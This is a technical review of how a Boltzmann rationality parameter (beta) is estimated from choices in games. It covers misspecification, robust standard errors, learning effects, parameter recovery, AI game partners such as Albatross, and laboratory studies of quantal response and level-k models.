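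The same thing happens when the record combines several people. Suppose half the players in a group have β = 0 and go Right 50% of the time, and the other half have β = 6.36 and go Right 96% of the time. The group averages 73%, so the estimate is again 1.99, although the mean β is 3.18. The estimate is too low because each increase in β raises the rate of Right by less than the one before. A player with the mean β of 3.18 would go Right 83% of the time, compared with the group's 73%.

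If the reward for both going Right rises to 4, the value gap becomes 1.5 and a single player with β = 1.99 should go Right 95% of the time. The group goes Right only 75% of the time, because half its members are still guessing. Refitting β to these rounds would give 0.73, and an analyst might conclude that higher stakes had made people less rational.

### Mistakes that ignore the stakes

Under the choice rule, people make fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher, but a fixed blind spot produces the same mistakes at any stakes. Suppose the human never errs in ordinary rounds but always wrongly goes Left in one unfamiliar layout, which appears in 10 rounds out of 100. If the value gap is 0.5 in every round, the estimate is 4.39. If the gap is instead 1.5 in those 10 rounds, the same ten mistakes lower the estimate to 1.63. The model then predicts that the human goes Right in only 69% of the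 ordinary rounds, although they do so in all of them.

Inattention has a similar effect. A human who tosses a coin in 10% of rounds and otherwise takes the better action chooses correctly 95% of the time, whatever the gap. The estimate of β is log(0.95/0.05) divided by the gap, which is 5.9 when the gap is 0.5 and 1.96 when it is 1.5. It falls in inverse proportion to the gap, even though the human's behavior is the same. When a record contains several gaps, lapses at the largest gaps lower the estimate most.

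### Choices based on the wrong values

A person can also respond sensibly to values that differ from the real ones. With two actions, one kind of decision and a uniform prior policy, the estimate is then

β = person's own β × (gap they perceive / real gap)

Limited lookahead is one cause of systematic error. Suppose an action gains 2 now but loses 1 on the next move, while the alternative gains nothing. The real gap in value is 1, but someone who considers only the immediate payoff sees a gap of 2, so the estimate is twice their own β. If the later loss is 3, the real gap is −1 and the estimate is minus twice their own β. Short-sightedness can therefore make a person look more rational than they are when the quick gain happens to be the right choice.

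False beliefs about the rules distort the estimate in the same way. A human who thinks that both players going Right pays 3 instead of 2 perceives a gap of 1 instead of 0.5, which doubles the estimate. One who thinks it pays 1, the same as both going Left, perceives no gap, so their estimate is 0 however carefully they choose. The same distortion occurs when the analyst, rather than the human, has the payoffs wrong.

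### Choices that depend on earlier ones

Some people repeat their last move without thinking. Suppose that in each round the human repeats the previous move with probability 0.8 and otherwise makes a fresh choice, going Right 73% of the time. In the long run they still go Right in 73% of rounds, so the estimate still approaches 1.99. But 100 rounds hold about as much information as 11 independent ones, so the standard error is about 1.35, three times the usual 0.45. A human who decides once and never reconsiders would give an estimate of plus or minus infinity, depending on which move they chose.

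Learning changes the choice probabilities themselves. If β rises steadily from 0 to 4.33 over the record, the expected rate of Right is 73% and the estimate is about 1.99, close to the average β of 2.17. But by the last round the human goes Right with probability 90%, and a machine that used the pooled estimate to play the next round would predict only 73%.

Experience need not raise β without limit. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* assumes that precision improves only while the players' behaviour is stable. In some games, sharper responses make the players' adjustments to one another unstable, so past payoffs predict future ones poorly and precision stops rising. Wolpert points to another obstacle, variation in the payoffs. Against the coin-tosser, Right pays 2 or 0 and Left pays 1 or 0. A human learning from experience would find the gap of 0.5 between the average payoffs more easily if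 Right always paid 1 and Left always paid 0.5. A fixed β predicts the same play in both cases.

### Why the estimate depends on the states visited

The weights d(s) in the formula for D come from the record, so a misspecified fit depends on which states the human faced. In the example with two layouts, a human who behaves the same way in every record gets an estimate of 0.55 if the easy layout appears in 20% of rounds, 1.99 at 50% and 4.22 at 80%.

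Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) use this dependence to define misspecification in *Models as Approximations II*. They call a fitted quantity well specified if it does not depend on the distribution of the explanatory variables, which here are the states. They expect this condition to fail for most real data.

In a game, the other player influences which states come up. If an AI partner learns to steer play towards positions the human handles well, its estimate of β will rise, and it could mistake this for an improvement in the human. Comparisons between people have the same weakness unless those people faced a similar mix of decisions.

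### Standard errors under misspecification

The usual standard error assumes that the person's choices vary as much as the model predicts. Buja and colleagues show that sampling error in a misspecified fit comes from both the randomness of the person's choices in a given state and the randomness of the states. If one β were correct in every state, the fit would approach the same value whatever the mix of states.

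The human whose blind spot causes large losses shows how large the second source of uncertainty can be. Suppose each round has a 10% chance of using the unfamiliar layout, where the gap is 1.5 and the human always goes Left. The human's choices are completely predictable, so all the uncertainty comes from how many rounds use that layout. A record with 7 such rounds gives an estimate of 2.5, and one with 13 gives 1.05. The usual standard error, computed from a record with 10, is 0.39.

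A more reliable formula replaces the model's variance with the observed deviations:

robust standard error = √(Σₜ [Q(sₜ,aₜ) − E(Q|sₜ)]²) / Σₜ Var(Q|sₜ)

Statisticians call this a sandwich estimator, and it gives 0.71 in this example. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) recommends either a sandwich estimator or the bootstrap, which refits the model to many random resamples of the record and measures how much the estimate varies.

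The two formulas can agree even when the model is badly wrong. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) points out that some misspecifications leave the usual standard error valid. In the example with two layouts, the gap is always 0.5, and both formulas correctly give 0.45 if chance decides the layout in each round. If the experimenter instead fixes the number of rounds with each layout at 50, the true figure is 0.36, so both formulas give a value that is too large. *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors* (2026) describes the same pattern in linear regression, where robust standard errors are accurate for randomly drawn conditions but can be too large for fixed ones.

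Buja and colleagues assume independent observations and exclude time series, but in a game with many moves, each state depends on earlier moves and people repeat themselves. An analyst with many separate games can resample whole games, or people if the record covers a group, but this isn't possible with one long game.

David Freedman argued that a robust standard error is of little help if the estimate converges to a meaningless number, an objection cited in both *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors* and *Linear Model and Extensions*. The objection is only partly right for β, because the limit is the β that would produce the human's average payoff over the same mix of states. A valid interval around it is useful for comparing performance on that mix, but it does not show how likely the human is to make a particular mistake.

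### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct way to account for blind spots is to let β differ between states. With known payoffs, an analyst can fit a separate β in every state that offers actions of different value, but each estimate then uses fewer choices. Dividing 100 rounds equally among ten states raises the standard error from 0.45 for a single β to about 1.4 for each state's β. With two actions per state, the separate values also fit any behaviour perfectly, so the analyst cannot test them, and they don't predict behaviour in states outside the record.

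Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, avoids some of this by making β a weighted sum of features of the state, so that similar states have similar values. Lerner's model covers whole paths through an environment and gives each path ξ the probability

P(ξ) ∝ exp(−Σ β(s) c(s))

where the sum runs over the states on the path and c(s) is the cost of being in s. As with a single β, one person's behaviour can't separate β(s) from unknown costs. Lerner therefore assumes several people with the same costs but different patterns of skill. In a known game this difficulty disappears.

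In this formula, a low β(s) reduces the weight of the cost of s in decisions anywhere on the way to s, so it describes someone who minds entering s less. To describe someone who makes more mistakes once in s, β(s) has to multiply the action values instead, when the person chooses an action there. Lerner's evidence is also thin, since Lerner recovered the model's own parameters from simulated paths in a small grid world but did not carry out the planned tests on human data.

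When people differ from one another, a mixture model is appropriate. It estimates the β of each type of player and the share of players who belong to that type. If every person makes one choice at the same value gap, the data cannot distinguish a mixture from a single β, since both predict the same overall rate. Repeated choices by each person make it possible to distinguish them. Over 20 rounds, a player with β = 0 goes Right about 10 times and one with β = 6.36 about 19 times, so a dividing line at 16 would misclassify fewer than 1% of either type. However, the mixture's likelihood can have several peaks, and the analyst must decide how many types to allow.

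Types can also differ in more than β. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* applies this idea to a game in which players request between 11 and 20 and earn a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other player. In one variant, the model fitted poorly with a single type of player, but much better with players divided into naive ones, who always request 20, and strategic ones, who request less. But the analyst had to know what naive play looks like in that game.

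The same paper gives a reason to be cautious about inferring the causes of errors from a better fit. It adds accidental slips to its model, so players sometimes take an action next to the one they intended. In its examples, this typically raises the precision but hardly changes the predicted choices, as long as the slips are not too large. A record of choices would then be little help in working out how much of the error came from slips and how much from poor judgement. For errors that repeat, researchers have proposed the Boltzmann policy distribution, which assigns probabilities to whole policies instead of single moves.

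### People whose value estimates improve

If the person is learning, the analyst can let their estimates of the action values change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who tries to infer the rewards by watching someone learn. The learner follows the choice rule with a fixed β, but with an estimate Q̂ₜ in place of the true Q. The total error in these estimates over T rounds is assumed to grow no faster than T^α, with α between 0 and 1, so the average error shrinks to zero. The paper contrasts this with earlier work on inferring rewards from imperfect humans, most of which assumes that the human's policy stays the same.

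For this learner, they prove a bound on the error of a simple method that works back from the frequency of each action to the rewards. They also consider the case where the observer knows only that the learner's average loss from not taking the best action shrinks to zero. They prove that no method can reliably recover the full set of rewards in this case, although the observer can still learn which action is best, because a learner who settles on the best action need not show how much worse the others are. For much the same reason, an error-free record does not determine β. For the learner with a fixed β, it remains a conjecture that some method predicts the learner's eventual policy well.

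Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat β as given and the rewards as unknown, whereas in a known game the rewards are given and β must be estimated. If the person's value estimates converge to the truth, as they assume, the average value of the person's choices converges to what the choice rule would earn at that person's β. An ordinary fit that ignores learning therefore eventually finds β.

How soon it does so depends on α. Suppose a human with β = 2 plays Left/Right and in round t underestimates the gap of 0.5 by 0.5/√t, which corresponds to α = 0.5. After 100 rounds the estimate is centred on 1.62, which is 0.38 too low, with a standard error of 0.43. After 10,000 rounds it is 0.04 too low, with a standard error of 0.045. The bias shrinks no faster than the standard error, so the interval remains off-centre by almost one standard error however long the record is. With slower learning, the bias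 shrinks more slowly than the standard error and eventually becomes much larger than it.

Modelling the learning can remove this bias if the analyst knows the shape of the learning curve. But when all the rounds are of one kind, only the product of β and the perceived gap affects the choices, so a person whose judgement of the values improves looks the same as one who knows the values and becomes more careful. Adding an unfamiliar kind of round can help tell them apart, because only the first person would have to start learning again.

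### Checks that expose misfit

The fit matches the total value of the human's choices by construction, so agreement in the overall score is not evidence for the model. A better check is to group the decisions by value gap and compare the predicted and actual rates of the better action in each group. The players in the table all get an estimate of 1.99 from rounds with a gap of 0.5. The table assumes that the layout affects each player in the same way at every gap.

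| Player | Gap 0.1 | Gap 0.5 | Gap 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with β = 1.99 | 55% | 73% | 95% |
| Half with β = 0, half with β = 6.36 | 58% | 73% | 75% |
| Tosses a coin in 54% of rounds, otherwise correct | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Always correct in one layout, 46% in the other | 73% | 73% | 73% |

In practice the analyst fits a single β to all the gaps together, so the error is spread across them. For the inattentive player, equal numbers of rounds at gaps of 0.5 and 1.5 give a β of 0.82, which predicts that the player chooses the better action 60% of the time at the smaller gap and 77% at the larger. The model therefore predicts too many mistakes at the smaller gap and too few at the larger. With more than two actions, the analyst can compare the average value the human obtained with the model's expected value in each group of states.

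Sorting the rounds by layout can separate the last two players in the table, which calibration by gap cannot do. With 50 rounds in each layout, the model predicts 36.5 correct choices in each. The human with the blind spot makes 50 correct choices in one layout and 23 in the other, both more than four standard deviations from the prediction. The inattentive player would do about equally well in both layouts.

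The analyst can detect learning by splitting the record by time. The human whose β rises from 0 to 4.33 goes Right in 63% of the first 50 rounds and 83% of the last 50, and fitting β separately to each half gives 1.06 and 3.18. The difference between the two rates is a little over twice its standard error, so 100 rounds are barely enough to detect even this much learning. Repetition is easier to detect. The choice rule predicts that a Left follows a Left 27% of the time, but the human who repeats the previous move with probability 0.8 follows a Left with another Left 85% of the time.

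Comparing the two standard errors also helps check whether the model fits. *Models as Approximations I* develops a formal test based on the ratio of the two variances. This ratio is about 3.3 for the human whose blind spot causes large losses. However, the example with two layouts shows that a ratio of 1 does not mean the model fits.

The most demanding check is to fit β without certain states and then predict the choices made in them. In the example with two layouts, a fit to the easy layout alone gives an infinite β and predicts no mistakes in the other, where the human is wrong 54% of the time. Leaving out randomly chosen rounds would not reveal this problem, because those rounds contain the same mix of states as the rest. The human would be correct in about 73% of them, as predicted.

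## Tests on simulated players

Parameter recovery tests the fitting procedure. The analyst chooses a value of β, simulates a player who follows the choice rule with that value, fits β to the simulated choices and compares the result with the true value. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes this as a best-case check. If the estimates are biased or only weakly related to the true values, the code has a bug or the experiment has too few data. Successful recovery shows that the procedure works for players who follow the model, but it gives no evidence that people do, because the analyst wrote the rule that produced the choices.

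The result also depends on which values the analyst tries. The table shows where about 90% of the estimates fall when simulated players play 100 rounds of Left/Right against the coin-tossing partner.

| True β | Range of estimates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.3 to 2.8 |
| 5 | 4.0 to 6.4 |
| 10 | 7.8 to infinity |

Simulating only players with β up to 5 would show good recovery and miss the problem with skilled players. Wilson and Collins recommend simulating the range of values found by fitting real data, and plotting the recovered values against the true ones as well as reporting their correlation.

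An upper limit on the search for β can make recovery look better than it is. If the search stops at 10, about half of the simulated players with β = 10 get an estimate of almost exactly 10. This looks like perfect recovery, but about 95% of players with β = 15 get the same estimate.

### Opponents that follow the fitted model

In 2018, Grau-Moya and colleagues tested their online estimator, first on a grid of 5 by 6 cells. The machine loses 0.02 for each move and gains 1 for picking up an object. Neither player can enter a cell that the other occupies, so an opponent with a negative β gets in the machine's way, while one with a positive β helps it. A perfectly rational adversary could keep the machine from the object forever.

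In the tests, a machine with β = 10 played one simulated opponent with β = 5 and another with β = −10. The machine had to learn the action values and the opponent's β at the same time. Its estimate of β reached the true value for both opponents from each of three different starting guesses.

Trying several starting points was sensible because the likelihood can have more than one peak in a game with many moves. However, the test covered only two values of the rationality parameter in one small game. Both simulated opponents had the uniform prior policy that the estimator assumed and computed their action values with the same formula, so neither could have a habit, a false belief or a blind spot.

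The second game was a version of Pong, in which the machine used the fitted β to set its own strength. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained an opponent with β = −20 to face a machine with β = 50. With β fixed at 50, the machine was much stronger than the opponent. They then had the machine set its β to the absolute value of its current estimate of the opponent's β plus a margin Δ. The machine's score varied with Δ, and the two sides scored about equally when its β was close to the opponent's in magnitude.

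The even score suggests that the estimate was roughly right. This evidence is only indirect, because an overestimate would also give a nearly even score if play changes little above β = 20. The opponent had also trained against a stronger machine than the one it faced after balancing began, so its play may have deviated slightly from the model. Pong was therefore probably a harder test than the grid, but neither test involved humans.

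### Estimating β within a single game

*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) describes Albatross, a system that has to estimate β before the current game ends. The paper calls the parameter "temperature", but it works like β, where 0 is random play and 10, the upper limit, represents the best play.

Developers train Albatross in two stages. One neural network learns by self-play how players behave at any β from 0 to 10 when everyone in the game has the same β. A second network then learns how to respond to such players. During a game, Albatross fits β to the moves observed so far and passes the estimate to the second network.

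Albatross computes the other player's action values as if everyone else played like the first network at β = 10, but in training, weak players respond to others who are equally weak. In Left/Right, two players with β = 1 each go Right about 80% of the time. A partner with β = 10 would almost always go Right, which makes the value gap 2. An estimator based on such a partner would therefore return log(0.80/0.20)/2, or about 0.7, instead of the true value of 1.

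The assumption also ties the estimate to one equilibrium. In the paper's example, two players each get 4 if both choose the first action and 2 if both choose the second. A player who always chooses the second gets the lowest estimate the system allows, even though the second action is the best reply to a partner who always chooses it too.

To measure how much estimation errors reduce reward, the researchers paired Albatross with the first network at a known β and compared its reward with that of a version given the true value. In Battlesnake, where snakes on a grid try to outlive one another, the difference was small. In Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen, estimating β reduced reward somewhat with strong partners, by an amount that varied between kitchens. The researchers attribute the loss to random error in the estimates. The upper limit of 10 may contribute, because any error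 in the estimate for a partner at the limit must be an underestimate.

The opponents in the main Battlesnake tests chose moves by simulating possible continuations, not by following the choice rule, and more simulations made them stronger. Albatross earned more against them than AlphaZero did, a program trained only against strong play. Its advantage was generally largest against weak opponents, but in one version of the game it was largest against opponents of medium strength. Adapting to the opponent evidently helped, but this comparison doesn't isolate the value of estimating β, because Albatross had also trained against weak players.

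The researchers also fitted β to AlphaZero and got 9.99, almost the upper limit of the search. AlphaZero still finished below Albatross in a four-player tournament, because it played as if its opponents were strong when many were not.

### A partner copied from human play

In the main Overcooked test, the partner was a network trained to imitate recorded human play. The two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and share a reward of 20 for each soup they serve. Across five kitchens, Albatross earned on average 37.6% more than PECAN, the previous best system. Its estimate of the partner's β settled within 10 to 30 time steps of a 400-step game. However, one version of Battlesnake lasts at most 24 steps, and the paper warns that the method may not suit even shorter games. For those, it suggests starting from a prior distribution over β.

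The paper reports that the estimate converges towards the partner's "true" temperature, but it doesn't define this term for a partner that wasn't built with a β. The imitating network reproduces human action frequencies and doesn't necessarily follow the choice rule. The "true" temperature most likely means the value that the estimate approaches over longer play. If so, it is the limit of a misspecified fit, the β whose predictions are closest to the partner's behaviour. An estimate approaches that limit almost by definition, so its convergence is weak evidence that the model fits. Consecutive moves in a kitchen also depend on one another, so 30 of them may contain much less information than 30 independent choices.

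A separate experiment gives better evidence that the estimated β is useful. In it, Albatross played the whole game with a fixed β instead of estimating one. In four of the five kitchens, it earned the most reward when the fixed β was close to the estimate. Small errors made little difference, but a large overestimate of the partner's rationality lowered the reward significantly.

Overestimates of the partner's rationality probably lower the score because of how Albatross divides the work. In one kitchen, the partner has a shorter route to the serving counter. If Albatross estimates that the partner is rational, it leaves the finished soup to them and fetches an onion for the next one. If the partner never collects the soup, the team earns nothing for it. Albatross serves the soup itself when it estimates that the partner is weak.

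The best fixed value also varied between episodes, because the partner played better in some situations than in others. A running estimate can sometimes follow these changes, so using one may earn more than using any constant.

The exception was Forced Coordination, a kitchen in which one cook can reach only the onions and dishes and the other only the pots and the serving counter, so they must pass things across a counter to make soup. When Albatross trained there with nearly random partners, it hardly ever received a reward, so it learned little about how to respond to a low β. It therefore earned more when given a β higher than the one estimated for its partner. Forced Coordination was also the only kitchen in which Albatross did not beat every rival system. The problem seems to lie in how Albatross responded to the estimate, so we can't tell from this result whether the estimate was wrong.

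The simulated partner also differed from the people it imitated. In the recorded games, 58% of human actions were "do nothing", which the researchers suspect was because the game moved too fast for people to react. Following earlier work, they removed this action from the imitating network and made the network move at random whenever it had been stuck in one place for more than three steps. Removing the action leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged, but the fit then ignores all the time people spent standing still. The random moves probably lower the estimate. The resulting β therefore describes the edited network and isn't an estimate for the people whose play it copied.

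Albatross also did well with partners that did not follow the choice rule at all but used fixed scripts, such as putting onions or dishes everywhere in the kitchen. In five of six tests, it earned a higher average reward than Hidden-Utility Self-Play, which includes partners with odd goals in its training. In three of those five, the difference was within the reported spread. An estimate can therefore lead to good responses even when the partner does not fit the model behind it.

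### Fitting rewards and temperature together

Virk and colleagues (2025) also simulate players who follow the choice rule, but in their simulations the analyst doesn't know the payoffs. Each random game has two players with opposed interests and ten actions each. Five features determine the payoffs, and both players have a temperature of 2 (β = 0.5). The method estimates the temperature and the feature weights together, given the true length of the weight vector.

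Across 50 trials, the errors shrank with sample size at nearly the theoretical rate. On a log-log plot of error against sample size, the slope was −0.49 for the weights and −0.48 for the temperature, compared with −0.5 in theory. With 10,000 observations, the estimated weights were on average 0.12 away from the true vector, which had length 1. Reducing that to 0.012 would take about a million observations.

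The players in these games are close to random, so precise estimates need a lot of data. An action's value is an average over the opponent's ten actions, so the values differ little, and at β = 0.5 a player chooses most actions between 8% and 12% of the time. We can therefore learn little about skilled players from these results. The method also takes the logarithm of each action's observed frequency, so it fails if a player never chooses one of the actions, which is more likely with skilled players.

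Virk and colleagues also ran an older method that requires the analyst to supply the temperature. These are the errors in the weights with 10,000 observations:

| Temperature (true value 2) | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Estimated with the weights | 0.12 |
| Fixed at 2 | 0.14 |
| Fixed at 1 | 0.50 |
| Fixed at 4 | 1.04 |

The last two rows almost exactly match what the scale ambiguity predicts. Halving the temperature halves every weight, which moves a weight vector of length 1 by 0.5, and doubling it moves the vector by 1. The joint method did slightly better than the older method did with the correct temperature, but the comparison is uneven because only the joint method was given the vector's true length.

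In games with eight states, the slopes were −0.52 for the rewards and −0.54 for the temperature. The reward slope stayed close to −0.5 when the analyst also had to estimate how moves lead from one state to the next. But the simulation drew the same number of choices in every state. In recorded play, some states come up far more often than others, so the rare ones would have much less data.

One experiment did fit a wrong model, which left out one of the five features. The error in predicted behaviour remained fairly small and fell as the sample grew. Virk and colleagues don't report the error in the temperature for this case, but it should persist however large the sample. The vector of the four remaining weights typically has a length of about 0.89, so assuming a length of 1 would overstate the temperature by roughly 12%.

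### When β trades off against other parameters

Cognitive scientists often fit β to people who don't know the action values at the start and have to learn them. In the standard model that Wilson and Collins describe, a reward r changes the value of the chosen action to

Q + α(r − Q)

where α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. The person then chooses by the usual rule with a uniform prior policy. The analyst has to estimate both α and β, and different combinations can produce very similar choices.

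Suppose one option always gives a reward of 1, the other always gives 0, and both values start at 0. The table shows how often two simulated learners choose the better option after it has rewarded them a given number of times.

| Rewards so far | α = 0.06, β = 5 | α = 0.03, β = 8.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 68% |
| 10 | 91% | 91% |
| 40 | 99% | 99.8% |

Two learners can make nearly the same choices even though one learns values twice as fast (a higher α) and the other responds to them almost twice as strongly (a higher β). A recovery test can reveal this problem. If the simulated values of α and β are unrelated but the recovered ones are correlated, the parameters are trading off against each other. Wilson and Collins suggest redesigning the experiment or rewriting the model in terms of other parameters, and reporting the trade-off if neither helps. The same difficulty can arise when the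 human knows the game's payoffs but still has to learn how the other player behaves.

*Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* reports a trade-off so strong that the researchers could not estimate the two parameters separately. They fixed the learning rate at 0.06 for everyone, and recovery then looked excellent, with correlations above 0.99 for every remaining parameter. But the simulated learners presumably had the same fixed learning rate, so the test could not show whether 0.06 was right for the real participants. To address this, the researchers repeated their model comparison at six learning rates from 0.01 to 0.20.

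Studies differ on which values of β are hard to recover, but their findings are compatible. Wilson and Collins warn about very large values, because above a certain point they all produce almost the same behaviour. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, recovery worked well for β between 1 and 36, except at the very low end. Someone who chooses almost at random reveals little about what they have learned, so a low β makes the learning rate hard to estimate. When the action values are known, low values of β are easier to recover than high ones.

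In simulations of a task in which the better option changes from time to time, *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* found maximum likelihood estimates far less reliable than estimates that use the whole group's results as a prior distribution for each person. The prior should help most with people who make few mistakes, but it also pulls the estimates for unusual people towards the average, which is a drawback for a system that has to adapt to one of them.

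β can also absorb differences in how much people care about rewards. *Interpretation of individual differences in computational neuroscience using a latent input approach* simulated people who multiply each outcome by a personal sensitivity and then fitted a model that left the sensitivity out. In this model the learned values grow in proportion to the sensitivity, so the fitted β should too.

The curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra payoff loses its appeal, is especially hard to separate from β. Suppose a simulated human values a payoff x at x raised to the power r, with true values r = 1 and β = 2. They play 100 ordinary rounds of Left/Right against the coin-tosser and 100 in which both going Right pays 4. If the analyst knows r, the standard error of β is about 0.26. If the analyst has to estimate both r and β, the standard error of β rises to about 2.0, as large as β itself,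 and the two estimates have a correlation of −0.99. Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2022), in *Structural Parameter Interdependencies in Computational Models of Cognition*, found similarly strong correlations in several well-known models that combine a subjective value function with a probabilistic choice rule. Their simulations also showed that these correlations make real differences between groups harder to detect.

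### Biased players treated as noisy

In most of these tests, the simulated player makes the same kind of error that the estimator assumes. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference*, instead simulated people with systematic biases by changing the equation that a rational planner would use to value future rewards. A robot tried to infer what these people wanted. When it treated a biased person as rational but noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. It could learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one if it had the correct model of the bias, because some biases make behaviour depend more visibly on the rewards.

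In a known game, treating a biased person as noisy leads to bad predictions. Suppose the human always goes Right in one screen layout and Left in another, and each layout appears in half the rounds. If the analyst assumes a coin-tossing partner, the fitted β is 0, and the model predicts Left and Right with equal probability in every round. A machine that uses this prediction always goes Right and earns an average of 1 per round. A machine that accounts for the layouts matches the human every time and earns an average of 1.5.

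## Laboratory games with human players

In a laboratory experiment, the researcher writes the rules and pays people by the points they earn, so the payoffs are about as well known as they can be with human players. If a single β describes a person or a population, an estimate from one game should also predict play in another.

In their 1995 paper on quantal response equilibrium, McKelvey and Palfrey fitted β to data from two-player laboratory games that other researchers had already run. Most of the games resembled matching pennies, with a Nash equilibrium that requires players to randomise. Within a game, the maximum likelihood estimate of β generally rose as the players gained experience, though not always steadily. According to a literature survey by Wright and Leyton-Brown, McKelvey and Palfrey compared the model only with Nash equilibrium, and only on the data used to fit it. This comparison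 favours quantal response equilibrium, which can hardly fit worse because it approaches a Nash equilibrium as β grows. Predicting play in games not used in the fit is much harder.

### One β for twelve games

In 2008 Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura published an experiment on 12 two-player games with two actions per player. Nisan and Noti (2018) describe the design in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*. In each of 108 independent sessions, four row players and four column players played a single game for 200 periods, with new random pairings every period. In total, 864 people made more than 170,000 choices.

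Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, gives 1.05 as the best-fitting β for all 12 games together, after correcting errors in the original paper's fits. This value minimises the squared distance between predicted and observed choice frequencies, averaged within each game and summed across games, so it is not a maximum likelihood estimate.

Maximum likelihood and least squares agree if the choice rule is correct and the record is long, but they can differ if the rule is wrong. Suppose the human in Left/Right chooses Right in 60 of 100 rounds with a value gap of 0.5 and in 99 of 100 rounds with a gap of 1.5. No single β fits both frequencies. Maximum likelihood gives 1.94 and least squares gives 1.56. The estimates differ because likelihood heavily penalises a model for predicting many mistakes where the human made almost none, while least squares treats an error of five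 percentage points the same at 95% as at 50%.

The fitted β also varies between sessions, which the single value of 1.05 does not show. In one of the games, Up pays the row player 10 against Left and 0 against Right, while Down pays 9 against Left and 10 against Right. In Nisan and Noti's example session, the column players chose Left 68% of the time, so Up was worth 6.8 on average and Down 9.32. The row players chose Up 11% of the time, which gives them a β of 0.83.

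Noti used the fitted value for a different purpose, which also shows how much it matters. She hid one payoff at a time and tried to work it out from the choice frequencies, taking β as 1.05. In the session just described, suppose the hidden payoff is the 10 for Up against Left. The answer depends on the assumed β as follows:

| Assumed β | Inferred payoff (true value 10) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.6 |
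| 0.83 | 10.0 |
| 1.05 | 10.8 |
| infinity (Nash equilibrium) | 13.7 |

Across the whole data set, quantal response equilibrium and three other behavioural models recovered the hidden payoffs more accurately than Nash equilibrium did, but also made some large errors. A method by Nisan and Noti, which assumes that people are more likely to play in ways they would regret less, produced fewer close estimates but had a smaller mean squared error.

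So a single β is good enough for some purposes, even across 12 games. But the estimate of 1.05 came from the same sessions in which Noti then hid the payoffs, so we don't know whether it would work in a new game. Each participant played only one game, so the experiment can't show whether a person's β stays the same across games. The frequencies are also averages over eight people and 200 periods, which mix skilled players with careless ones and early play with late.

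### Players who expect little of their opponents

Wright and Leyton-Brown tested predictions in new games. They pooled ten published data sets, with 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games, and studied only unrepeated play, so players could not learn from earlier rounds of the same game. They converted all payoffs to expected cents to put β in a common unit. They fitted each model to about nine tenths of the games, predicted the choices in the rest, and repeated this with many divisions of the games.

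Models in which people think only a few steps ahead were an alternative to quantal response equilibrium. In these models, level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players respond to level-0 players, and level-2 players respond to level-1 players. In the plain version, called level-k, players above level 0 usually take the best action, and their occasional errors do not depend on how much those errors reduce their payoff. In the related cognitive hierarchy model, each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels.

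Noisy response and limited reasoning each explained something the other did not. Quantal response equilibrium, which models noisy response, predicted better than the level-based models of limited reasoning on some data sets, but worse on others and on the pooled data. Quantal level-k, which combines the two ideas, did best overall. All of these models predicted better than Nash equilibrium on the pooled data. In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that at least one player took.

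In the fitted quantal level-k model, 32% of people are at level 0, 42% at level 1 and 26% at level 2. Each level has its own β, and so does the belief that level-2 players hold about level-1 players. The last column shows how often someone with that β would choose the better of two actions if it were worth 10 cents more:

| Parameter | β per cent of payoff | Better action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 players | 0.16 | 83% |
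| Level-2 players | 0.56 | 99.6% |
| Level-1 players, as level-2 players see them | 0.05 | 62% |

Taken literally, the estimates imply that the most sophisticated players hardly ever make an expensive mistake but think that others make them all the time. Georg Weizsäcker reported something similar in *Ignoring the rationality of others* (2003), where subjects behaved as if they underestimated their opponents.

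Beliefs about a partner's rationality affect the estimate of a human's own β. In Left/Right, a partner who responds to a coin-tosser with a β of 2 goes Right 73% of the time. A human who expects that and also goes Right 73% of the time has a β of 0.84. If the human instead thinks that the partner's β is 0.5, they expect the partner to go Right only 56% of the time, and the same behaviour implies a β of 1.45. Quantal response equilibrium assumes that players' beliefs about each other are correct, so when it is fitted to the data, the effect of a mistaken belief is attributed to β.

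However, Wright and Leyton-Brown suspect that the belief of 0.05 is partly an artefact. Quantal level-k assumes that level-2 players respond only to level-1 players and never to the 32% of people who choose at random. If real players respond to both groups, the model can fit their behaviour only by having level-2 players believe that level-1 players choose almost at random. So they tried a model in which everyone above level 0 has the same β, knows it, and responds to the true mixture of lower levels. Its β is 0.20, and it predicted held-out games significantly better than quantal level-k, despite having two parameters instead of five.

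The estimates of β are therefore 0.16 and 0.56 for two types of player under one set of beliefs, and 0.20 for all players under another. The simpler model is probably the better choice, although the models that predicted best had seven or more parameters and did allow false beliefs. Their performance also varied more across divisions of the games, which may be a sign of overfitting.

The large share of level-0 players also affects the estimate of β. If a third of people in Left/Right choose at random and the rest respond as if their opponent does, an overall rate of 73% Right implies that the rest choose Right 84.5% of the time, so their β is 3.4 instead of 1.99. The share who choose at random is hard to estimate. In plain level-k, which has its own random errors, the interval for the level-0 share runs from 1% to 42%, because the data don't distinguish level-0 players from higher-level players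 who made an error.

Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023), in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, question the assumption that level-0 players choose at random. They suppose that these players don't think about their opponents but still look at the payoffs, and favour actions with a high best case, a high worst case, an equal split or a large total for both players. They tested this on games with three actions per player that each participant saw only once. This model of level-0 players accounted for most of the improvement in predicting choices and inferring preferences, and the choice of model for the strategic players mattered less. Quantal response equilibrium without such level-0 players could give inaccurate estimates of people's preferences.

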